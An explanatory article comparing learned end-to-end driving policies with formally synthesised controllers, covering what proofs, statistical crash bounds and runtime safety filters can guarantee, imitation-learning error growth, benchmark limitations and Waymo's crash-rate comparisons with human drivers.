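# End-to-end learned driving policies and controller synthesis: why each struggles to give safety guarantees

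## What does it mean to guarantee that a car drives safely?

In a self-driving car, software uses readings from cameras, radar or laser scanners to do some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Engineers have two broad ways of producing the part of that software that decides how the car moves. They can train a neural network on large amounts of driving until it turns sensor readings into sensible motion. Or they can describe the car and its surroundings mathematically, state exactly what the car must and must not do, and have a computer work out a controller that meets those requirements. The trained network handles ordinary traffic, but the evidence for its safety is mostly the number of crashes per mile driven. The computed controller comes with a proof that it meets its requirements, though only for fairly small, simplified models of driving. People who work on these two approaches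 often mean different things by "safety guarantees".

### One car behind another

As a car drives, its sensors measure the road, the software picks an action, and the car moves. The surroundings then change, partly in response, as the driver behind brakes, a pedestrian hesitates, or a new stretch of road comes into view, and the sensors measure the new situation. Engineers say a system runs in *closed loop* when its own actions change what it senses next. In closed loop, a small steering error leaves the car in a slightly unusual position, and the next decision has to start from there. An open-loop test replays recorded driving and compares the software's proposed motion with what the human driver did, so the proposal never affects what the software senses next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of learned driving, that open-loop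 scores often fail to measure collision avoidance or recovery from the software's own mistakes.

A car's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. The policy may be a page of code that a programmer wrote or a neural network with millions of weights set by training.

One car following another in a single lane is about the simplest traffic situation that still contains the real difficulty. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) models this situation in a highway case study, using a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs and checks the steps. Two cars of equal length, each with a position, a speed and an acceleration, travel along a straight lane. Neither can reverse or exceed a fixed top speed, and there are limits on how hard a car can accelerate or brake. The car under study, called the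 ego car, may not always get full power from its brakes, but it always gets at least a stated minimum. It observes the road at least once every T seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals, and the other driver may change behaviour at any moment. "No collision" means that the positions of the two cars stay at least one car length apart.

All of that together is a *model*, the mathematical description of how the car and its surroundings can move. The model sets bounds on what the driver in front can do but doesn't predict what they will do, so within those bounds they may brake hard for no visible reason.

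The requirement that the cars stay a length apart is a *specification*, a precise statement of what the car must always, never or eventually do. Specifications can be much more complex. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 review by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, describes how researchers write traffic rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". One example from the review is G(por → (sd U pos)), where G stands for "always" and U for "until". It requires that whenever a pedestrian is on the road (por), the car slows down (sd) until the pedestrian is on the sidewalk (pos). Other versions of the logic add time limits, so an engineer can require the car to come to a full stop within five seconds.

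In formal methods, the branch of computer science that this work comes from, a safety specification is any requirement that something undesired never happens. "Stay in lane at all times" qualifies, as Mehdipour and colleagues note, although changing lanes is often fine. A requirement that something good eventually happens, such as reaching the destination, is called a liveness specification. A parked car satisfies any specification that only forbids driving into things, so the specification must also require progress. Even then, a controller can be safe but nearly useless if it drives very slowly to guard against events that almost never occur. This loss of speed or progress is called *conservatism*, and it usually accompanies a strong guarantee.

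A car travelling at motorway speed five metres behind a stationary lorry has not hit anything yet, but it is not safe, because it cannot brake or steer away in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to systems that supervise a controller during operation, therefore distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set contains the states that would count as safe if the controller had no limits on what it could do. The *safe set* is the part of the constraint set within which the controller can keep the car, given its actual brakes and steering. Wang, Cohen and colleagues define this exactly in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026). A set S is safe if it lies inside the constraint set and if, from every state in S, some sequence of control actions keeps the system in S for as long as the guarantee is to last. If the guarantee is to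 last forever, they call S control-invariant.

Their running example is a small vehicle on a race track, whose state consists of five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. If the vehicle is on the track and within its speed limits but pointed at the barrier from a few centimetres away, its state is in the constraint set but not in any safe set, because it can't turn or slow down fast enough. Roboticists call such states "inevitable collision states". For the two cars in the lane, whether a given gap is in the safe set depends on both cars' speeds and brakes, and on how long the ego car might go before its next observation.

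### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A guarantee that a car drives safely may be a proof, a statistical bound or a promise to enforce safety while the car drives.

A proof, unlike a test, covers every behaviour the model allows. Mehdipour and colleagues note that formal verification has to account for all possible executions of a system, while monitoring checks the execution in progress or a finite set of recorded ones. Prebet and colleagues use a deliberately simplified car to show an old method for covering infinitely many drives. The car is at position p on a line and must keep p above zero, as if there were a wall at zero. Its controller picks a velocity v, which takes effect instantly, and picks again at least every T seconds. It may choose only velocities for which p + Tv > 0.

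Suppose p is positive when the controller chooses. Until the next choice, the car's position cannot fall below the smaller of p and p + Tv, and both are positive. So p is still positive at the next choice, and the same argument applies to every later choice, however long the trip lasts. Standing still always passes the test, so the controller always has a permitted choice.

This guarantee depends on the model matching the real car and its surroundings. If the computer stalls for longer than T seconds, or the car needs a moment to change speed, the theorem remains true but the car may still hit the wall. Some published proofs about following another vehicle also rely on a simplified model, in which the car in front keeps a constant speed. Mehdipour and colleagues caution that these proofs would not necessarily prove safety in mixed traffic, where human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians share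 the road with automated cars.

A statistical bound is an upper limit on the cars' underlying crash rate, with a stated confidence. To calculate it, a company drives its cars for a great many miles and counts the crashes. At 95 per cent confidence, repeated use of the method would produce a limit at or above the true rate at least 95 times in 100. The method requires no model of brakes or reaction times. A large part of its appeal is that nobody has to understand how the network inside the car works.

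But the bound only limits the rate of crashes, so crashes can still happen, and it doesn't predict which trips will have them. It also holds only for driving like that in the sample, so a million miles in dry suburbs support no conclusion about snow. Learned policies are also vulnerable to *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets on the road. When traffic changes in this way, the policy may get worse just as the old crash statistics stop applying to it.

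Neither a proof of safety nor a bound on the crash rate implies the other. A fleet may have an excellent crash rate even though its cars crash every time they meet some rare arrangement of traffic. A controller with a flawless proof may still crash often if the proof assumed dry asphalt and the roads are often icy.

Runtime enforcement is a guarantee about individual actions. A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes while the car drives, and replaces it if it fails the check. When the policy chooses from a short list of discrete actions (faster, slower, change lane), engineers usually call the filter a *shield*. When the filter overrules the policy, a simple, checked controller called the *fallback controller* takes over. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of learning in control engineering, emphasises that filters work independently of the policy. A filter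 can therefore check the actions of a neural network that no one can analyse. For the cartoon car, the check would be whether p + Tv > 0.

This guarantee depends on assumptions even though the checking happens on the real road. Wang and colleagues state that the system must start inside a set where the fallback controller can keep it, and that the filter must reject every action that fails the check. Working out which actions to reject also requires a model. Finally, the filter needs a correct value of p, because if the sensors miss the wall, a correct calculation will approve the wrong action.

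### Learned drivers and computed controllers

The older way to organise a self-driving car is to split the work into modules. Iberraken and Adouane (2023), in *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, list the usual ones as localisation, perception, motion planning, decision-making and control, and contrast this design with "end-to-end" systems, which do the work in a single block. In the narrowest sense, an end-to-end system takes in an image and outputs a steering angle. A network called ALVINN did this in 1989, using images from a camera and a laser range finder.

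The term has since broadened, and Guan and colleagues call it "increasingly overloaded". Their own definition deliberately includes systems with internal structure. UniAD, a well-known example, has recognisable stages for perception, mapping and prediction, but its designers organised all of them around the final planning target. An *end-to-end policy* is therefore one that developers train as a whole, from sensor data to a trajectory or a control command, even if it has learned intermediate stages. Those stages may make a network easier to inspect, but they don't guarantee safety, because the list of objects it detects is itself a learned output and can be wrong.

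Outsiders easily confuse two mathematical tasks, controller synthesis and verification, because both end in a proof. *Controller synthesis* computes a controller that satisfies a given specification in a given model. *Verification* checks by proof whether an existing controller, perhaps a neural network, satisfies the specification. For the cartoon car, a verifier would check whether there is any positive p at which a trained network picks a velocity that breaks p + Tv > 0. If there is, the verifier returns that position as a counterexample. Prebet and colleagues point out that a network that passes can drive without a monitor, which helps where no obvious fallback exists.

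Synthesis avoids building a controller and then discovering that it is unsafe, but it has to search for a controller, and a continuous world has infinitely many states. One common remedy is an *abstraction*, a finite, simplified version of the model on which a computer can finish the search. Both methods need a model and a specification, and if the specification omits cyclists, the proof doesn't cover them.

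### Where the guarantee is supposed to hold

Makers intend their self-driving cars to drive only in certain conditions, which are called the *operational design domain*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of a draft UN regulation, lists what a manufacturer would have to describe: geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users to expect. A domain is different from a model of how those road users behave. For example, "daytime city streets without snow" is a valid domain, but it contains no equation for how a scooter moves. Still, a safety proof can cover at most the domain. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, state that verification and synthesis can guarantee safety only with respect to a specified domain, and then ask what happens when the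 car leaves it.

It also matters who is driving. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the official American definitions. Driver assistance covers Levels 1 and 2, where the system may steer, brake and accelerate but the human must stay fully and continuously engaged. Automated driving systems cover Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over on request, while at Level 4, everyone in the car is a passenger within a limited domain. A crash rate for a driver-assistance system therefore reflects the software together with a human driver, attentive or not, and can't be applied to the software alone.

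Regulators have recently agreed on a format for arguing that a driverless system is safe, but not on a numerical threshold for safety. On 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems. Makers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported, that it drives at least as well as a competent human. They must do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated domain. A safety case could include proofs, crash statistics and runtime checks. The draft that Sidley described set no quantitative performance thresholds, but it did require that the system's driving behaviour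 "shall not cause a collision". Proving that a system meets this requirement would take a precise definition of "cause", which is hard to give.

Fremont and colleagues borrow a useful idea from system design called a contract, which states what a component may assume about its environment and what it must deliver when those assumptions hold. Few claims about self-driving cars are written this way, so readers usually have to work out the contract themselves. For both learned drivers and synthesised controllers, the question is which claim holds, in which situations, and under what assumptions.

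## How does an end-to-end policy learn to drive, and what does training leave unconstrained?

Most end-to-end policies begin by copying people. Engineers record human drivers and cut the recordings into pairs (s, a), where s is what the sensors measured at one moment, usually along with the car's speed and route, and a is what the driver did next. They then adjust the network's weights to make the *imitation loss* as small as possible. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, define it in essence as

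L(π) = E[ℓ(π(s), a)]

Here π(s) is the action the policy picks in situation s, ℓ measures how far that action is from the driver's, and E is the average over the recorded pairs. Researchers call this *behaviour cloning*, and it is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs.

ALVINN learned to steer by imitation in the late 1980s, and in 2016 a larger network called PilotNet steered a car on real roads from camera images. Neither could be told which way to go. The correct turn at a junction depends on the route as well as the camera image, so later networks also receive a route command. UniAD followed in 2023, with its stages organised around planning. Most systems from 2025 and 2026 output a trajectory for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle, and many generate several candidate trajectories and pick one.

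### What a low average leaves open

A policy can have a very low average loss and still fail completely in some situations. Suppose ℓ is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, and one recorded moment in a million shows a lorry lying on its side across the lane. If the policy hits the lorry every time, its average loss rises by only one millionth, far too little to affect training noticeably. If the recordings contain no overturned lorry, the loss doesn't depend on what the policy does when it meets one.

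The loss also measures distance from the driver's action rather than danger. It penalises passing ten centimetres closer to a kerb as much as passing ten centimetres closer to a cyclist. As Guan and colleagues point out, a recorded trajectory is only one driver's choice on one occasion. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average squared error goes through the middle. Planners that generate several trajectories avoid this, but they need a reliable way to rank the safe ones first.

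### How small errors add up

Driving adds a difficulty that photo classification doesn't have, because a policy's actions determine which situations it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss of performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

Divide a drive into T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose that along the human's own drives, the policy disagrees with the human with average probability ε per step. The chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is then at most Tε. If there is none, the policy drives exactly as the human did, at the same cost. If there is one, the car may end up in situations that the training data never covered, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every step, or T in total. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T. Writing J for the expected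 cost of a whole drive,

J(policy) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of a disagreement is at most 0.1 and the extra cost is at most 10. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the limit on extra cost to 40. At 1,000 steps, which is 100 seconds of driving for a policy that acts ten times a second, the limit reaches 1,000. That is the highest cost possible, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

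*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers train a first policy on human driving and let it drive. They record the situations it gets into, ask an expert for the right action in each, add the answers to the dataset and train again. After several rounds, the data include situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

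To see why this helps, imagine the policy driving the first t steps and the human driving the rest. Raising t by one gives the policy one more step. This changes the cost only if the policy disagrees with the human at that step, and then by at most u, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the human drives from then on. Going from an all-human drive to an all-policy drive takes T such changes, so

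J(policy) ≤ J(human) + uTε

With the same numbers and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier limit. (The full theorem for DAgger adds a constant that does not grow with T.) But ε is now the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, where 0.001 may be harder to achieve. The limit also depends on u, which is small for a slight drift within the lane because a human can correct it at once. For pulling out in front of a lorry, u could be as large as T, and the limit is then 10 again.

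Later work has weakened the claim that the cost of behaviour cloning must grow quadratically with T. The derivation above adds up T separate chances of a disagreement, whereas Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, directly bounded the chance of any disagreement in a whole drive. They used the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the human's action. Summed over a drive, it measures how well the policy predicts the human's entire sequence of actions. With n recorded drives and a finite set Π of candidate policies, the chance of departing from the human anywhere in a drive is at most about log|Π|/n, however long the drive is. Multiplying by the worst cost, T, gives a bound that grows linearly with T, or not at all if the cost of a whole drive has a fixed ceiling. Ross and Bagnell's inequality still holds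 for a given ε, but it gives a pessimistic estimate of how much data a policy needs.

This result assumes that the human always acts the same way in the same situation and that some candidate policy matches the human exactly. Neither assumption quite holds for driving, because people notice things that the car's sensors miss, and they make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert who acts at random with probability η at each step, and asked how much data a learner needs to match the expert's error-free performance. With recordings alone, the data needed can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − η) for every added step. For η = 0.1, a hundred extra steps multiply it by about 38,000. If the learner can ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner itself reaches, as in DAgger, the data needed grows only polynomially.

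Steering raises another problem, because steering angles are continuous and no network reproduces them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for some systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. In their simulations, it also helped to commit to several actions at a time or to use diffusion models, which generate actions from random noise. Depending on the assumptions, then, errors may grow exponentially with the length of a drive or not grow with it at all, and it is unclear which assumptions best describe a car in city traffic.

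### Training beyond the recordings

DAgger is hard to use on public roads because an unfinished policy has to make mistakes while an expert provides the correct actions. Developers have found several other ways to add the missing situations to the training data.

One approach is to perturb the training data. ChauffeurNet, a planner from 2019, was trained on artificially disturbed versions of recorded driving, so its training data included examples of recovery. This works only to the extent that the disturbances resemble the policy's real mistakes.

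A driving policy can also learn from a privileged teacher. In a simulator, the teacher is a program that can read the exact position of every object, and the student is a network that learns to copy it using only camera images. Because the teacher is software, it can label any situation the student reaches. But it may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, whom the student cannot see. LEAD, a 2026 system, therefore reduces the mismatch between what the teacher knows and what the student can observe.

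Reinforcement learning trains a policy without a teacher. The policy drives in simulation, and training adjusts it to increase a numerical reward, so it learns from the consequences of its own actions. When Chen and colleagues surveyed the field, no end-to-end driver trained this way could compete with imitation. Developers now often use reinforcement learning after imitation. WAM-Flow, for example, includes a stage of training with simulator rewards for safety, progress and comfort. Developers still have to choose the rewards, and Chen and colleagues warn that simple ones can encourage risky driving. Standard reinforcement learning also maximises the expected total reward, so faster progress on every other trip can outweigh a rare crash.

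World models are networks that predict how a scene will develop. WoTE, a 2025 system, uses a world model to predict the outcome of each candidate trajectory before selecting one. Guan and colleagues caution that these predictions may be least accurate in rare situations, where planning depends on them most.

Vision-language-action models, such as SimLingo and ORION, start from networks trained on images and text and learn to produce driving actions as well. Researchers hope the networks' general knowledge will help in unfamiliar scenes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested this in simulation by putting a small group of pedestrians in the car's lane, walking ahead of it. SimLingo collided in 87 per cent of runs, and its text output often referred to a car or cyclist that did not exist.

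### The wrong reason for the right action

A policy can match the human driver on every recording and still rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of an imaginary car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. If that network drove the car, it would wait for the light before braking, and because the light comes on only when the car brakes, it would never start braking.

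They reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this was a small number in the corner of the screen. An expert's previous action predicts the next one well, so in *Pong* the network with the extra input had a lower error on held-out demonstrations, but it scored worse when it played.

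The same pattern appears in earlier driving results from a realistic video game. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when the two policies drove, the one that saw the path covered less distance (145 units against 269) and had more collisions (an average of 6.5 against 3.4). The comparison shows that extra information can improve the imitation score while making the driving worse, though the collision counts varied a lot and the results don't prove that causal confusion was responsible.

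Current systems also rely on misleading cues. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested how PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives exact object positions from the simulator, handles roadworks. It scored 100 out of 100 on the usual layout, but 0 when they removed the traffic cones and left the large construction sign in place. It had apparently learned to change lanes when cones were present, but not that it must avoid hitting objects.

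### Why good scores can mean bad driving

Like the imitation loss, an open-loop test measures how closely a policy matches the human only in situations that the human reached. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores for seven systems. UniAD's planned paths were the closest to the human's, yet it had the second-worst driving score in closed loop. Across the seven systems, the rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36, where a perfect predictor would give −1, and with so few systems it could easily be chance. The paper also cites an earlier finding that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best open-loop results of its time on a standard dataset.

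NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, scores each four-second plan on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Its scores predicted closed-loop results much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight, came third overall on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. The study attributes the drop to penalties for driving too slowly.

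The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, in which a policy drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. A collision with a pedestrian halves the score for a route, while driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7 under one version of the rules. The highest driving score in the study's list was 89.15 out of 100, for SparseDriveV2, which completed 70 per cent of routes without an infraction. A policy can therefore score highly and still make frequent mistakes, and the score measures progress as well as safety.

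CARLA benchmarks also tend to reuse scenarios from training. Fail2Drive addresses this with 100 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair are identical except that one contains something new. Across seven learned systems, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 per cent relative to the familiar routes. The four strongest systems went from nearly perfect scores to zero when a large wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the way. One of them, TransFuser++, had a laser scanner that could measure the distance to the wall regardless of what was printed on it.

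| Benchmark | How it tests a policy | What a good score cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | Compares plans for rare, recorded real-world scenes with paths that human raters preferred | Whether the car would recover from its own errors |
| NAVSIM | Scores short plans in recorded real traffic that does not react | How others would respond, and what would happen after the four seconds |
| Bench2Drive | Drives simulated routes among reacting traffic | Safety on real roads or in unfamiliar scenes |
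| Fail2Drive | Drives matched pairs of familiar and altered simulated routes | Robustness on real roads, or to changes that nobody thought to include |

### One network or separate modules?

Despite these problems, training the whole system together has advantages over a modular design. Chen and colleagues argue that engineers optimise separate modules for different goals, such as detection accuracy for the detector and safe, comfortable driving for the planner. Joint training optimises the detector to support planning. In a modular system, each module also passes on only a summary of what it received, so errors and omissions accumulate from one module to the next. A learned planner also replaces the hand-written rules that modular systems usually use, which Chen and colleagues describe as often ineffective because road situations vary so much.

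Fail2Drive gives this argument some support. In scenes that called for slowing down or stopping, the four strongest systems lost only 7.2 per cent of their combined score when the objects looked unfamiliar. Some braked for deer and zebras without having seen either in training. But when a scene required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road, they lost 53.6 per cent. At one blocked road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed, so joint training had not ensured that the planner used what the network detected. A rule-based driver scored far higher on the altered routes, but the comparison is unfair because that driver had exact simulator data and the researchers had extended its rules to cover these scenes.

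The best-known argument on the other side concerns how much data is needed. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), both at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, considered how to check that a system fails with probability at most ε. A system with twice that failure rate still fails only once in 1/(2ε) examples on average. With far fewer examples, testers will probably see no failures whether the rate is ε or 2ε, so they need on the order of 1/ε examples. They add that training probably takes several orders of magnitude more.

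Now suppose that a failure requires several things to go wrong together, such as the camera missing a car, the radar missing it, and the car being in a dangerous position. Call these events z₁ to z_k. If earlier failures raise the probability of each new one by at most a factor c, then

P(failure) ≤ cᵏ × P(z₁) × … × P(z_k)

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples with none of the three events would support a limit close to this at 95 per cent confidence. Testing the whole system as a black box would take around 10¹⁸ examples.

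Nearly all of this advantage comes from c being small. If whatever hides a car from the camera also hides it from the radar, the second sensor adds nothing, and c for that pair is a million instead of 1.1. Measuring c is also hard. Testers would have to collect many cases in which the camera fails and see how often the radar fails in them. For one-in-a-million events, this takes on the order of 10¹² examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua see a physical reason for optimism, since a car in a dangerous position is close and so easier to detect. This is plausible for ordinary cars, but less so for strange objects lying in the lane.

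Their bound for the complete system also includes the probability that it fails even though every module worked. They give the example of a tyre explosion and assume that such cases are rare enough to ignore. This term also includes scenes that nobody specified, which are the scenes that advocates of end-to-end training care about most. Without further assumptions, limiting this term to ε again takes about 1/ε examples. The product formula also doesn't require a modular driver. A learned policy with a separate emergency brake crashes only if both fail, so the same calculation applies if their failures are nearly independent.

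More recent theory about multi-step computation in general supports a more modest version of the claim. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reports that a learner that sees only final answers needs a number of examples that grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If the learner sees every intermediate step, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), however, constructs a case in which the final answer can be learned from no examples, although learning the individual step takes many. Labels for intermediate stages can therefore greatly reduce the data needed, but end-to-end systems such as UniAD already train with them.

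## Can road miles and simulation show that a learned driver is safe?

Benchmark scores don't show how often a car will crash on real roads. The direct way to find out is to drive it there and count the crashes. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a company has to drive a very long way before a record without one is good evidence of safety.

### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a car causes r deaths per mile on average and the deaths occur independently of one another. The probability of driving n miles with no deaths is then e^(−rn). If r is the human rate, this probability shrinks as the miles add up. Once it reaches 5 per cent, a spotless record is surprising enough to rule out that rate, or any higher one, with 95 per cent confidence. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 and solving for n gives

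n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

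NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives almost the same rate for 2025, 1.10, which brings the requirement to 272 million miles. The requirement rises as human drivers become safer, so the estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* raises it to 294 million.

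These calculations assume that nobody dies during the test. At the 2025 rate, one death raises the required distance from 272 million miles to about 431 million, two raise it to 572 million and three to 705 million. These distances would show only that the car is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring its death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the car were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80 per cent chance would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the car were only 5 per cent safer.

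Fleets have grown since 2016. In June 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the robotaxi company's driving at more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months, but 11 billion would take over 50 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates can be tested with fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries.

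Their calculation treats the car as a complete unknown. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a system-safety mailing list discussion, a reliability researcher who signs as Lorenzo argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence in the car's safety. Suppose an engineer gives even odds that a car is ten times safer than human drivers or exactly as dangerous. After 272 million miles without a death, the probability that it is the safer kind rises to 94 per cent. If the engineer had started at 10 per cent, it would reach only 62 per cent. The same miles can therefore support quite different conclusions, depending on the earlier design work and testing.

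### The best record so far

Waymo's safety update of 24 September 2026 covers more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. A separate layer in Waymo's system checks the trajectories that the learned part proposes, so the record applies to the combination rather than to a pure end-to-end policy. The cars can also request information from a remote human in confusing situations.

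| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences on Waymo's data page. For example, if 55 fewer serious crashes is a 94.8 per cent reduction, the human figure must be 58 and Waymo's 3. Waymo shows its own confidence intervals as error bars on graphs. The intervals in the table come from the standard formula for rare, independent events and treat the human figure as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

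The human crash rate is an estimate. Waymo's researchers start from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where the cars operate, keep only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, they also assume that 32 per cent are not reported to the police, and raise the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The other two rows are not corrected this way, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too. The researchers can't adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

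A more basic mistake is to compare rates that count different things. For every million miles driven in 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 about a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a speeding SUV hit it from behind. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. If the police report confirms the severity, such a crash is included in Waymo's total in the top row. Front-to-rear collisions made up 88 of the 183 injury crashes,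 and the reduction for these was only 48 per cent. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404.

Empty cars complicate the comparison, because nobody inside them can get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes in the federal reports had no passenger aboard. Among the more severe crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28 per cent of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of those with human drivers. The driverless figure rises to 44 per cent when only occupied cars are counted, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that the improvement is real, though the injury figure may still slightly overstate how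 safe the software is.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It includes them under "serious injury or worse" and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. At most three of the crashes in the top row could have been fatal, but Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 272 million that the 2025 rate requires. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcyclists.

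### A check from outside

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal crash reports for the driverless cars and state police databases for human drivers. These sources are hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people report far less. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes met that standard.

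Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of roughly 60 to 76 per cent for that reduction.

This range leaves out the uncertainty in judging which crashes people would report. Jang used a language model to classify the same kind of reports and found that the companies' written accounts often omit relevant facts. In 46 per cent of the crashes where another field named a police agency, the model classed the crash as not reportable and the account didn't mention the police. Such omissions could make a driverless fleet look safer than it is. But human drivers would have had about 203 reportable crashes over the same distance, so the advantage would disappear only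 if the IIHS team had missed another 139.

Results vary widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. Waymo began limited service in Austin only in 2024, the last year of the study, and IIHS cautions that the sample was small. Waymo's own figures, which now include 21 million miles in Austin, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there.

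San Francisco's weak result is more puzzling. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. This is plausible, because San Francisco has the largest reduction of the five cities in Waymo's data on injury crashes, at 90 per cent. The periods also differ, but San Francisco ranks third of four by one definition and first of five by the other, which is a reason not to read much into the ranking.

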